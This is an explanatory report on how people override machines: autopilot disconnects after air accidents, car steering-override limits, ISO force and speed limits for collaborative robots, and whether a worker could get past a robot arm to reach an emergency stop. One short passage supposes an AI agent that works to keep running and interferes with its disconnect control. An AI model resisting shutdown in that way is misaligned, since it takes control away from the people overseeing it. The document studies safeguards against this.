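Airliners have a quick-disconnect button for the autopilot on the pilots' controls, which Airbus calls the "instinctive disconnect" button. In a 1999 letter, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) quoted a warning from the maker of the MD-11 that pilots should never apply force to the controls while the autopilot is engaged, and should disconnect it immediately if they are unhappy with what it is doing. The NTSB approved of the wording but worried that some pilots might not know of the warning, because many airlines flying the MD-11 used their own manuals.

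Such a rule is easy to follow only if the pilot knows that the autopilot is on. On 15 December 2014, lightning struck a Saab 2000 turboprop near Sumburgh in Shetland after its crew had abandoned an approach. The pilots thought the autopilot had disconnected, and the commander pulled back on the controls. According to *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO*, a record kept by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the autopilot was still engaged and trimmed nose-down to regain its selected altitude. The aircraft pitched to 19 degrees nose-down and descended at up to 9,500 feet a minute. It began to climb again 1,100 feet above the sea.

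The same conflict had occurred at Nagoya twenty years earlier, on a different manufacturer's aircraft. The FAA told the AAIB that it knew of no other large airliner without at least one of three protections. Some autopilots disconnect when the pilot applies enough force, and some when the pilot uses the main trim switch. The third protection is a cut-out that detects when the pilot is working against the trim and either stops the trim or disengages the autopilot. British regulators later ordered a change to the BAe 146 so that using its trim switch would disconnect the autopilot.

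US and European rules require that an autopilot create no hazard when pilots apply force to override it, but the authorities have disagreed about how manufacturers can meet that requirement. The AAIB wants every autopilot to disconnect automatically when a pilot applies significant force, with no automatic trim working against the pilot. Europe's aviation regulator accepts a suitable warning and a crew procedure as an alternative, partly because some designs have no force sensors. The FAA originally argued that automatic disconnection might not be feasible on older aircraft types. In June 2024 it said it had adopted the AAIB's recommendation in its final guidance, though the AAIB was still waiting to see the text.

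The AAIB argues more convincingly that warnings and procedures cannot reliably overcome people's instinctive reactions when an aircraft does something unexpected. The Saab's pilots pulled because the nose was not moving as they wanted, and they had no reason to press a disconnect button for an autopilot they believed was off. With a force-triggered disconnect, their instinctive pull would have switched the autopilot off.

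### The 50-newton limit in cars

Car regulators instead limited the force a driver needs to override automated steering. An early draft of the rules said only that the system must suppress "excessive" intervention so that the driver could still steer. OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, asked for measurable thresholds in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). The 2018 text of UN Regulation No. 79, published by the UN body UNECE, includes one, the 50-newton limit described earlier.

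The industry tested the 50-newton figure on a bench, and according to OICA, all the participants agreed that they could easily handle that force and that it suited every category of automated steering. This is reasonable support for the figure, but a person at a test bench expects the wheel to resist and is not in a car that has just swerved. The regulation has changed several times since 2018. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists amendments that took effect in January and September 2024. Its summaries mention lane markings, the activation of automated steering and the boundary with the newer rules on driver assistance, but not a change to the force limit. Under those newer rules, according to UNECE, the driver remains responsible while the system is helping to steer, which would be unfair if the driver could not override it.

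The A300 modification disconnected the autopilot once a pilot exceeded a threshold of 15 kilograms of force, or about 147 newtons. That is nearly three times the figure for cars, but the car limit caps the effort needed to override the system, and the driver may have to keep making that effort while the system continues to steer.

A limit on the effort needed to override the autopilot would not have been enough at Nagoya. The first officer moved the elevators despite strong resistance, but he could not stop the autopilot from using a second, more powerful surface to counteract them. An effort limit works best in a machine such as an ordinary car, where the driver and the automation steer the same wheels. If a machine has another way to produce the motion, the designer also has to make sure that the override applies to it.

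### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

None of these systems aimed to stay in control. The A300's autopilot was working as designed in a mode the crew had selected by accident, while MCAS and the A330's computers were responding to false data. MCAS came back each time a pilot released the trim switch because Boeing had written a rule that reset it, and the rule would have worked the same way if the pilot had wanted the help. The autopilot at Nagoya disengaged as soon as the first officer switched it off, and the cut-out switches had stopped MCAS on the flight before the Lion Air crash.

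Nothing in these accidents interfered with the disconnect control, but an AI agent that worked to keep going could. Like the factory accidents, these accidents can't show how often such an agent would resist. They are better evidence of how people react. Trained professionals with a disconnect control close at hand first pushed, pulled and trimmed against the machine, often without knowing what was opposing them. A factory worker with less training and a moving robot arm in the way is unlikely to do better.

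These aircraft also injured people differently, by crashing or throwing them around the cabin rather than through the controls in the pilots' hands. The 50-newton and 15-kilogram figures describe how hard a person must push to override a machine. The limit on how hard a robot arm may press on a worker's hand has to come from measurements of pain and injury instead.

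## How much force may a robot exert on a person?

The usual limits depend on which part of the body the robot touches and whether that part can move away. A robot may press on a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase, and may strike a free hand with up to 280 newtons. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, whether it is trapped or free. ISO set these limits near the onset of pain, assuming that contact too light to hurt will not injure anyone.

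### Letting the robot touch people

The limits apply to power and force limiting, the method of sharing space that allows contact but caps its force and pressure. DGUV lists several ways to do this, including touch-sensitive covers, force and torque sensors, and limits on speed and range. Early designs estimated the contact force from changes in the motor current and stopped the arm after a collision, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). But a contact sensor can react only after contact begins, so the robot must also move slowly enough to keep the initial impact within the limits.

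Since contact is always possible, the robot has to move slowly even when the nearest person is on the other side of the room. The sensor-based alternative, speed and separation monitoring, avoids this. Some researchers have proposed switching between the two methods depending on how far away the person is.

A force-limited arm is only one component of an application. A US technical report on test methods, which StandICT.eu summarises, warns that such a robot is not safe "out of the box".

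The limits began in Germany, where the accident insurers' research institute, the IFA, searched the literature and databases for injuries from external mechanical strain. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the IFA used its findings to set reference values for impact, clamping force and pressure. The insurers' recommendations and a later pain study at the University of Mainz became the main basis for ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots. ISO warned in the specification that the values were "expected to evolve in future editions".

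In February 2025, most of the specification became part of ISO 10218-2, the half of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) that covers complete applications. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that ISO moved the contact limits unchanged into an annex. ISO labels that annex "informative", so the limits are guidance, while the requirements for power and force limiting are in the main text. An integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a workplace, could in principle justify different limits.

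### Trapped or free to recoil

ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp a body part against something else, such as a table or another part of the machine. In transient contact, the body part can recoil. People tolerate more force in a brief blow than under steady pressure, so ISO doubles the limits for transient contact, except at the face and skull.

The table combines ISO's body model, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023), with the doubling rule that Zanella and colleagues describe.

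| Body region | Quasi-static limit (N) | Transient limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Forearms and wrists | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 |

The effective mass is how much of the body's mass is involved in the collision. An average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but ISO uses 2 because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the thigh, ISO uses the full body weight of 75 kilograms, since a standing person can't pull a leg back from the impact.

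ISO limits pressure as well as force. According to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute for factory automation, the force limits apply to blunt contact and the pressure limits to "semi-sharp" contact, such as with a fairly narrow edge. A narrow part can reach the pressure limit while its force is well below the force limit.

The line between the two kinds of contact is unclear. In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the specification defines them in one place by whether the person can recoil and in another partly by how long the contact lasts. Almost all collaborative arms now react to a collision, usually by backing away. If an arm hits a hand against a table and retreats within a fraction of a second, the hand cannot recoil but the collision is brief, so the contact could count as either kind. A white paper from the testing company TÜV Austria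 treats a contact as transient if it lasts no more than half a second and the person can withdraw afterwards. An integrator who reads the rule that way is allowed twice the force and, as the calculation below shows, a far higher speed. Kirschner and colleagues found that a 2020 draft of the new standard clarified the terms somewhat but did not resolve the problem.

### The experiments behind the numbers

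The Mainz researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. They used an algometer, a device that presses on the skin with slowly increasing force, and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Its tip was a metal stamp 14 millimetres square with rounded edges.

That is good evidence for the pressure limits, but it doesn't cover the force limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Mainz results apply only when a semi-sharp part clamps the body. ISO took its limits for blunt contact from the literature, and Behrens and colleagues call them preliminary. The force limits in the table are therefore less certain than the pressure limits.

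The doubling for brief contact also initially had little evidence behind it. Fraunhofer IFF reviewed the literature, found only a few studies of impacts, and concluded that they could not be used to set the limits. More recent work does support the factor's approximate size. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a clinical trial of impacts at two points on the body, found that the pain threshold for impact was typically about twice that for pinching.

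Behrens and colleagues set out to replace the preliminary limits by testing 112 people at 28 points on the body. To imitate clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a stamp into the body at a millimetre a second. When the volunteer felt slight pain, they pressed a switch and the stamp sprang back. To imitate a collision, the researchers swung a pendulum at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the blow hurt. They used pendulum weights of 16.5 and 6.5 kilograms, roughly the range of a collaborative arm's apparent mass in a collision. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles just before a blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because an impact there might have affected essential nerves.

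Men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so Behrens and colleagues built a statistical model that gives a limit for any chosen percentile of a mixed workforce. This is more useful than a single limit because an employer can see roughly what share of the workers each limit protects from pain.

Other studies have been narrower. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 points on the body, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 men at 29 points. The second study measured both the onset of pain and the most pain the men could bear, which gives some idea of the margin between them.

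Pain is a convenient measure because volunteers can report it before any damage occurs. Much less is known about how much force causes bruising and other minor injuries. Older injury research mostly used dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, and focused on severe harm such as skull fractures. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, cite a 2021 finding by Behrens and Elkmann that injury begins at about three times the force that causes slight superficial pain. The same group has since published a statistical model of blunt impact injuries to the hand and arm. A threefold margin would be comfortable, but the estimate comes from one research group, and Lucas and colleagues say the relation between pain and injury is not fully understood.

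### From a force limit to a speed limit

A designer can set a robot's speed but can't directly set the force of a collision, because that also depends on what the robot hits. ISO relates speed to force with a model that treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's mass moves at speed v, the body part is at rest, and the spring, with stiffness k, represents the flesh.

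As they meet, the robot slows down, the body part speeds up, and the spring compresses until both move at the same speed. The force peaks at that moment. Because the total momentum stays the same, the shared speed is m_robot × v / (m_robot + m_human). The two masses moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision, and the difference has gone into the spring:

energy in the spring = ½ μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

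The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring pushing back with force F stores energy of F²/2k. Setting the two expressions equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within its limit:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO and some earlier researchers derived this by assuming that the collision is fully inelastic, with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary. The force peaks before any rebound starts, so the result is the same however much rebound follows.

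For the robot's mass, ISO takes half the mass of all its moving parts and adds the load. This comes to about 12 kilograms for a Universal Robots UR10e arm holding a one-kilogram tool. In a collision with a free hand, the reduced mass is then 0.57 kilograms. With a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 280 newtons, the highest speed is about 1.35 metres per second. For the chest, the reduced mass is 9.23 kilograms and the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, so the same force limit allows only about 0.58 metres per second. The highest speed is 1.22 metres per second for the forearm and 0.13 for the face. Kirschner and colleagues use the same inputs for the hand but list a speed of 1.25 metres per second for the UR10e, slightly below the 1.36 that the formula gives.

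A robot can move more than twice as fast near a hand as near a chest because the hand is so light that the robot knocks it out of the way. At 1.35 metres per second, the robot has about 11 joules of kinetic energy, but only about half a joule goes into compressing the hand.

This works only if the hand is free to move. If it is trapped flat against a table, the calculation has to treat its mass as infinite, and the reduced mass is then the robot's full 12 kilograms. With the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons, the highest allowed speed falls to 0.15 metres per second, a ninth of the speed for a free hand. If the robot hit the trapped hand at the free-hand speed of 1.35 metres per second, the model predicts a force of nearly 1,300 newtons. That figure is very rough, because a real arm would detect the contact and brake, and real flesh is not a perfect spring. It is still far more than a threefold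 margin between pain and injury would cover.

Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO for lowering the permitted force in quasi-static contact without changing the effective mass of the body part. In the example, that gives a speed of 0.68 metres per second, at which the same model predicts about 640 newtons on a hand that can't move. Their criticism seems right, because the lower limit is meant for people who are trapped, but the calculation assumes they aren't.

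### Measuring the force

Integrators also check the finished application by letting the robot hit a measuring device and measuring both force and pressure. The device contains a spring about as stiff as the relevant part of the body, with a pad on top. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) covers springs from 10 newtons per millimetre, for soft parts of the body, to 150, for hard ones, used with a pad seven millimetres thick.

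Few testers own devices with every stiffness, so the IFA's spreadsheet converts the limits for the device they have. It calculates how much energy the body part could absorb between the force at which the robot detects contact and the maximum permitted force. It then finds the reading at which the device would absorb the same amount.

In the IFA's example, people might get their hands or arms in the way of a robot that detects contact at 50 newtons. The back of the hand is the hand's most sensitive part, and the limits there are a force of 250 newtons and a pressure of 205 newtons per square centimetre, measured on a device with a 75-newton spring. The limits for the arm, measured with a softer spring, are 150 newtons and 145 newtons per square centimetre. If a reading is too high, the integrator can slow the robot down and measure again.

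These limits come from the newer German experiments and are lower than ISO's transient limits of 280 newtons for the hand and 320 for the forearm. The arm limits are only roughly comparable, because the IFA's figure covers the most sensitive point on the whole arm and depends on the spring. Still, the comparison suggests that ISO's forearm limit may be too high.

The IFA recommends at least two measurements, one with a hard device and one with a soft one. It warns that many applications in earlier studies exceeded the limits unnecessarily because their safety parameters were wrong. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that testing three contact points for two body parts takes a little over five hours, and an integrator has to repeat the tests whenever the application changes. A factory that regularly rearranges its robots will be tempted to rely on the formula instead of measuring.

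For trapped hands, relying on calculated speeds would be a mistake. Kirschner and colleagues took four commercial arms and used a formula to calculate the speed at which each should exert exactly 280 newtons on hitting a hand that can't move. They then drove the arms into a measuring device at those speeds. A Techman TM5 produced 427 newtons near the centre of its workspace and 292 further out. A Kuka arm produced 368 and 279. The researchers didn't try the much higher speeds for a free hand, because they expected forces above the device's maximum of 500 newtons. When they repeated the tests for a person's back, most of the forces were well below the predictions, so using the formula would have slowed the robots unnecessarily.

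A robot's real impact force depends on how sensitively it detects contact and how quickly it brakes, which the formula leaves out. Both vary with the position of the arm. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that integrators start from maps of the forces measured for each robot at different speeds and positions, which would also shorten testing.

### Robots too weak to need strict controls

The 2025 standard puts very weak robots in Class I. A Class I robot has no more than 10 kilograms of moving parts, moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second and exerts no more than 50 newtons. It must be physically incapable of exceeding these limits, so a manufacturer can't get a stronger robot into Class I by limiting it in software. All other industrial robots are Class II, and IBF Solutions expects the vast majority to fall in that class.

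Class I robots need safety functions of only performance level b, two steps below the level d that is usual for Class II. This is reasonable if the arm can't do much harm even when its controls fail. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that manufacturers can reach level b with a single unmonitored circuit. But if the integrator adds a gripper that needs a more reliable stop, and the gripper's and arm's stops work together as a single function, the arm can limit the whole function to level b.

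Ferraro and colleagues report that 50 newtons is below the onset of pain at every point in the Mainz study. They calculate that this force, applied over half a square centimetre, would produce a pressure of at most 100 newtons per square centimetre, also below the Mainz thresholds. They note that the standard gives the minimum contact area for the test as half a square centimetre in one place and one square centimetre in another.

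The newest experiment makes their conclusion less secure. Lucas and colleagues pressed metal stamps of three sizes against the arms and hands of 11 men. Just above the elbow, a stamp seven millimetres square caused slight pain at an average of 20 newtons, and one 24 millimetres square at 32 newtons. Only the middle stamp, the same size as the one in the Mainz study, needed more than 50 newtons, averaging 64.

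This was a small study, and the operator increased the force by hand. The middle stamp surprisingly hurt least, and Lucas and colleagues can't yet explain why. But if other studies find the same, the standard stamp size may make people seem less sensitive than they are. A Class I robot would still be unlikely to injure anyone with 50 newtons, although it might hurt them.

### Too cautious or not cautious enough?

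Zanella and colleagues think integrators often slow robots down far more than necessary. If a robot can't tell which part of the body it might hit, the integrator has to assume the face. For a Franka Panda, a fairly light arm, this means a limit of about 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the person might also be trapped. They calculate that a robot with sensors good enough to recognise an arm or chest, and to rule out trapping, could move more than ten times as fast. Their figures for the hand are somewhat generous, because they allow about 2 metres per second when the 280-newton limit gives 1.4 for the same robot mass. With this corrected, the gap for the hand is still more than tenfold.

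They also object to how ISO estimates the robot's mass. The mass a person feels in a collision depends on the posture of the robot's arm and the direction of the blow, and ISO's formula usually overestimates it. A more exact calculation would generally let the robot move faster, although in some postures the robot would have to slow down.

Tests by Kirschner and colleagues give a reason for caution about that proposal. Using ISO's rough mass estimate, they calculated an allowed speed of 0.40 metres per second for the Franka arm against a trapped hand and measured at most 289 newtons, close to the intended 280. The more exact estimate allowed 0.55 metres per second, and the force rose to as much as 413 newtons. In this case, the overestimated mass seems to have compensated for things the model leaves out, such as the robot's reaction time, so correcting only the mass would remove that protection.

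Another way to relax the limits would be to base them on the energy that causes injury. Energy depends on both the force and how far it pushes into the body, and injury thresholds vary less between people than pain does. But the same energy can be harmless from a foam ball and painful from a needle, because the needle concentrates it on a tiny area. Reliable data on minor injuries are also scarce, so such a limit seems hard to set well at present.

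The needle also shows why sharp tools are a problem for the existing limits. Under ISO/TS 15066, sharp contact should be avoided in all cases, and neither the Mainz study nor the one by Behrens and colleagues used a sharp stamp. Under a pressure limit, the permitted force is proportional to the area of contact, so halving the area halves the permitted speed. A gripper or a metal part with a thin edge can therefore make an arm unsafe at a speed that was safe when its hand was empty. Slowing the arm does little to make a blade safe, because a blade can still cut at low speed.

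Most of the volunteers were also healthier than some people who work beside robots. Lucas and colleagues excluded anyone with past injuries or a clotting disorder, and the Mainz volunteers were all healthy. Older people tend to feel pain at lower pressures, and one study that Lucas and colleagues cite found the same for people with obesity. The standard covers working adults, many of whom are in their sixties or have old injuries. If the limit were near the average person's pain threshold, contact at that limit would hurt about half of them, so the percentile a committee chooses matters at least as much as how precise the measurements are.

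We learn even less from the experiments about prolonged contact. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft report on machines in general, has separate groups for sustained or trapping contact and for sliding contact. Zanella and colleagues say that prolonged contact has received little attention in robot standards, though it can strain muscles and joints even when no single collision is too hard. In an algometer test, the pressure stops as soon as the volunteer feels pain, so the test can't show what 140 newtons on the chest would do over ten minutes, roughly how long the robot in the 1984 die-casting accident pressed on the man it killed. The volunteers also didn't push back or keep reaching for something, as a person trying to get to a stop button would.

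## Do the force limits protect someone struggling with a robot over a control?

The force limits make injury less likely, but a robot can stay within them and still keep a person from reaching a stop button. ISO set them for brief, accidental contact, not for a struggle over a control.

### How a struggle differs from a bump

According to *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, a review of machines used in physical therapy, the pain limits in ISO/TS 15066 apply only to accidental contact. People usually touch a collaborative robot because of foreseeable misuse or a technical fault, whereas a rehabilitation robot touches its patient on purpose. A worker struggling with a robot arm over a control also touches it on purpose, and the contact can last as long as it does in therapy.

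The worker is also moving, and the force of a collision depends on how fast the robot and the person approach each other. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024) estimates collision forces with ISO's formula and, like ISO, assumes that the person is standing still. At 1.35 metres per second, the UR10e arm in the earlier example would hit a free, stationary hand with 280 newtons, exactly the limit. If the hand were reaching towards the arm at one metre per second, the same formula would give nearly 490 newtons.

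A struggle may not fit either of ISO's two kinds of contact. Kirschner and colleagues point out that a force that continues after the first impact can either clamp a body part or push it. If a robot arm keeps pushing against the forearm of a worker who still wants to reach the button, the contact lasts as long as clamping, even though the worker could withdraw. The worker may also try several times, and ISO's table doesn't set lower limits for repeated blows to the same place.

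Hands and wrists take most of the load. Figueroa-Jacinto, Armstrong and Zhou, in *An Investigation on Normal Force Distribution and Posture of a Hand Pressing*, found that people pushing a flat plate with their fingertips could exert only about half as much force as with the whole hand, because the finger joints reached their limit first. Someone shoving a robot with their fingertips may therefore be straining those joints before the robot pushes back. Limits on force and pressure at the skin also don't restrict how far the robot can twist a wrist.

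### A gripper over the button

Suppose a stop button with a raised collar around it is on a vertical panel at elbow height. A robot's gripper rests against the collar with a steady force of 100 newtons, covering the button without pressing it. IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, recommends that an emergency stop take between 20 and 50 newtons to press, so the same force on the button itself would trip it.

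The force is well below the 140 newtons that ISO allows on a trapped hand. If the worker's hand were already on the button when the gripper arrived, the gripper would probably press the hand against the button and stop the machine. If the gripper arrived a few centimetres to one side, it would trap the hand against the panel and the machine would keep running.

To uncover the button, the worker has to pull the gripper away with more than 100 newtons. Das and Wang, in *Isometric Pull-Push Strengths in Workspace*, measured how hard eight men and eight women could pull a handle with one hand. When they stood with the handle straight ahead, at elbow height and close to the body, the men averaged 108 newtons, which would be just enough, and the women averaged 66, which would be far too little. When they had to lean forward to reach the handle, the averages fell to 83 and 58 newtons, and neither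 would be enough to uncover the button.

Das and Wang suggest designing for a woman at the fifth percentile of strength, which they estimate by subtracting 1.645 standard deviations from the average. For the close, elbow-height pull, this is about 27 newtons, only about a quarter of what the worker needs. The figure is rough because it comes from eight students. Das and Wang also recommend using no more than a third of a person's maximum strength for sustained work, which matters if the worker has to hold the gripper back with one hand while pressing the button with the other.

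People might pull harder in a real struggle than Das and Wang's volunteers, who stood with their feet side by side and could not lean on anything or steady themselves with the other arm. In research Das and Wang cite, people's strength was 30 to 50% lower without bracing than when they could move a foot to brace themselves. If the same were true here, bracing would raise the average woman's pull to between 95 and 130 newtons. On the other hand, the volunteers pulled a comfortable round handle, which a gripper doesn't have.

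People can push much harder if they choose their own posture. When Figueroa-Jacinto and colleagues let 12 young adults do this, the men pushed forward with 252 newtons using the whole hand and the women with 143, while the men in Das and Wang's study managed only 89. But pushing forward would press the gripper harder against the panel. In the test closest to what the worker needs, people reached over the plate and pushed back towards themselves, and men and women both averaged about 85 newtons.

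The worker could also shove the gripper sideways. The 100 newtons would then add only friction, and most of the resistance would come from the motors holding the arm in position. ISO's contact limits restrict how hard the robot presses on a person but don't require it to move when a person pushes, so they wouldn't help the worker here. An arm with its brakes on could cover the button without pressing on anything.

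A force limit meant to prevent injury therefore doesn't guarantee access to a control. Even the weaker participants, the women, averaged 76 newtons with their fingertips, which is enough to press an ordinary stop button. But a robot pulling at the full 140 newtons would overpower the average man in Das and Wang's standing test at elbow height.

These comparisons combine separate measurements because researchers have done very little work on people struggling with robots. The closest experiments mostly involve cooperation. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), people who carried a load with a robot rated their freedom to move as they wished at 2.5 on average, compared with 3.8 and 4.4 for people with human partners in two other studies. *Built Different* (2024) reports that a Kuka arm that was supposed to follow the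 person steering it resisted with roughly 3 to 28 newtons, depending on its settings and the type of touch feedback it used.

*Human-Like Robot Impedance Regulation Skill Learning from Human-Human Demonstrations* (2025) comes closest to a contest between a person and a robot. In its "confrontational" exercise, a robot and one of the researchers practised pushing hands, a two-person Tai Chi drill. The exercise demonstrated a skill the robot had learned, but it doesn't show whether an untrained person could get past a robot's arm to reach a button, or pull free of the arm.

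### Pushing the arm to stop it

The worker may not need the button, because many collaborative robots stop when they sense contact. Rustler and colleagues describe stopping immediately after any detected contact as the common industrial strategy. The worker can therefore stop such a robot by pushing its arm, even without knowing that this will work. An autopilot that disconnects when the pilot pulls hard enough has the same advantage.

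This is a strong reply, and Rustler and colleagues' experience with their UR10e arm supports it. They wanted the arm to continue after mild collisions, but its internal safety controller stops it when the motor current gets too high or the arm strays from its path. Even on the least restrictive setting, this controller sometimes stopped the arm before their own software could, so they had to put 30 millimetres of foam on their measuring device to give the software more time. Such early stops would help anyone who had to push the arm.

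The reply works if the contact stop is part of the safety-related control system and the task controller can't disable the stop or change its threshold. Contact stops are protective stops, which by default need a higher performance level than the emergency stop. With such a contact stop, the worker in the covered-button example might stop the arm with a pull much too weak to move it.

If an integrator sets the robot to stop at the 140-newton pain limit for the hand, many people won't be able to push hard enough to stop it. A threshold near the 20 to 50 newtons needed to press a button would be more useful, although accidental bumps would then stop the robot more often. Sensors that measure motor current or joint torque may also barely register a push along the length of an almost straight robot arm, because it hardly turns the joints. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 advises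 against contact in such postures.

Frequent stops cost money, so Rustler and colleagues propose a method for avoiding unnecessary ones. The robot detects a contact, estimates the force of the collision and continues if the estimate is within ISO's limit. The method raised productivity by more than 45% in a mock sorting task, in which the arm bumped into hanging buckets of stones and pressed on a force gauge.

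That trade-off is sensible for accidental bumps, but it could be a serious problem for a person trying to stop the robot, because the estimate comes from the robot's speed and mass and doesn't include how hard the person is pushing. With the paper's figures for a human arm and a robot mass of 12 kilograms, any contact below about half a metre per second with someone free to recoil would count as acceptable. A worker could lean on a slow arm with their full weight and the method would let the arm keep moving. The UR10e's internal controller might still stop it, but a robot without that second layer of protection would keep going. The method also assumes only one collision at a time, and a person wrestling with an arm is likely to use both hands.

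A Class I robot is so weak, exerting no more than 50 newtons, that it may be safe enough without a contact stop. In that case, pushing the robot might only hold it back until the person lets go. Most of Das and Wang's volunteers could probably hold it back for a few seconds, but the fifth-percentile woman could not.

Even if pushing stops the robot, the gripper may still cover the button. If the robot resumes by itself once the pushing ends, the worker has gained only a pause, much as the driverless forklift stayed still only until someone had cleared the plastic from its forks. Other machinery may also keep running. In the 2025 requirements that IBF Solutions tabulates, an emergency stop must end all hazardous machine functions, while a protective stop covers only the ones its designers assigned to it. A contact stop might halt the arm but leave a saw running at the same bench.

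What the robot is holding can also make pushing it dangerous. Someone who grabs an arm holding a blade may cut themselves before the arm stops. A gripper that opens when the robot stops could drop a heavy part on the person's feet. The 2025 standards now call for a normal stop, separate from the emergency stop, that should halt the machine without unintentionally releasing its load. But pushing the arm might trigger a different function.

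### Releasing a trapped hand

Stopping a robot arm that has already trapped a hand may leave the hand stuck. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) compared several reactions on a parallel robot, whose platform is carried by jointed legs that can pinch a person as they fold. In tests at 0.05 metres per second, letting the robot go limp did not end the clamping, because a limp robot stops pushing but does not open the gap. Making the robot back away ended the contact fastest.

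*SafePR* (2025) describes a robot that identifies which joint is clamping and moves its legs to open the gap. The measured forces stayed within the ISO limits in all the collision and clamping tests. This suggests that a robot can release someone automatically, though an ordinary arm has different pinch points and would need its own tests. The robot also has to identify the clamp correctly, because moving the wrong way could trap the person against something else.

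Backing away would be the best response to a push in the covered-button example too, because it would uncover the button.

### Doors and gates that have to give way

People have been getting in the way of lift doors and powered gates for decades. Standards for new lifts have long limited the doors' closing force and required a device that reopens them if someone is in between, according to *Lift door passenger protection devices* (2018) by LEIA, the British lift industry's trade association. The European rule, quoted in Avire's *Elevator Light Curtains*, allows this device to be inactive for the last 20 millimetres of closing.

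The force limit on lift doors is a backup for when the reopening device misses someone. *Investigation into the Closing Force of Passenger/Goods Lift Automatic Power Operated Doors* gives the limit as 150 newtons, or 147 in some older standards. Its author, Meekin, analysed measurements from 48 lifts in service and found that 27% exceeded 150 newtons in at least one position. The force gauge went up only to 159 newtons, so it could not measure how far the worst doors exceeded the limit. Meekin also recommends making the detectors more sensitive, because the current standard only requires them to detect objects 50 millimetres across, and a child's fingers are much thinner.

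The doors' average closing force was a little over 100 newtons, about the same as the gripper's. Meekin observes that passengers commonly stall closing doors by hand, and he wants warning signs to discourage it. Many people can therefore hold back a machine pushing with about 100 newtons, at least when they can choose their posture and push against a broad, flat edge, but pulling a gripper off a panel is harder.

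Powered gates may press on a person with much more force at first but must reduce it quickly. DHF's *Code of practice for automated gates traffic barriers industrial garage doors* (2021), from a British trade federation, allows up to 400 newtons where a gate could crush someone in a gap of 500 millimetres or less. The force must fall to 150 newtons within 0.75 seconds and to 25 newtons within five seconds. According to Door Industry Journal's *20 years of automated gate standards* (2022), a gate that touches a person must also reverse immediately.

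By comparison, ISO's limit for a robot pressing on a trapped hand is lower, at 140 newtons, but it does not fall as the contact continues. If the gate rule applied to the gripper over the button, the gripper could press with 100 newtons for only five seconds and would then have to drop to 25. Almost anyone could then move it if the arm offered no other resistance, because 25 newtons is slightly less than the estimated pull of the fifth-percentile woman. Five seconds is still a long time in an emergency, and immediate reversal would be better.

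These rules protect people only if installers apply them. HSE's *Risks to pedestrians from crushing zones on electrically powered gates*, a notice from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes two children who died after sliding gates trapped them against the gate post. The gates did not detect the children, and the gates' closing force was not limited to the values in the standard. DHF does not consider force limits "universally safe", and its code requires sensors as well, such as light beams, where untrained people are likely to be affected. If a gate is the only way out of an enclosed area where people could come to harm, it also needs a manual release.

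DHF makes an exception for doors that close to contain a fire, which do not necessarily have to limit their force. It warns that a person caught in such a door would also keep the door from containing the fire, so the installer has to provide adequate warning before the door closes.

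## How does an emergency stop work, and when is cutting power dangerous?

On most factory robots, the emergency stop is a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. Pressing it removes power from the motors, and brakes then hold the arm still. An arm bolted to the floor is usually safe in that state. Cutting power makes some other machines more dangerous, such as an electromagnet holding up a steel plate or a robot balancing on two legs.

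### From the button to the brakes

An emergency stop button has two electrical contacts behind it, and a small current flows through each while the machine runs. Pressing the button forces both contacts open through rigid parts, which should separate even a contact that has lightly welded shut. The button then stays in until someone twists or pulls it out, so a person can hit it and get clear.

Pressing the emergency stop button interrupts a current, and the machine stops when that current disappears. A cut cable or loose terminal therefore also stops the machine. If pressing the button sent a current instead, a broken wire could go unnoticed until somebody needed the stop.

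Each contact has its own wires to a safety relay, a unit that controls the power to the motors. Larger machines instead use a safety controller, a computer with duplicated processors that check each other's results. Either device opens two switches wired in series in the motors' supply, so that if one sticks closed, the other still breaks the circuit. The relay also compares the two contacts' circuits. If only one loses its current, the machine stops and the relay blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.

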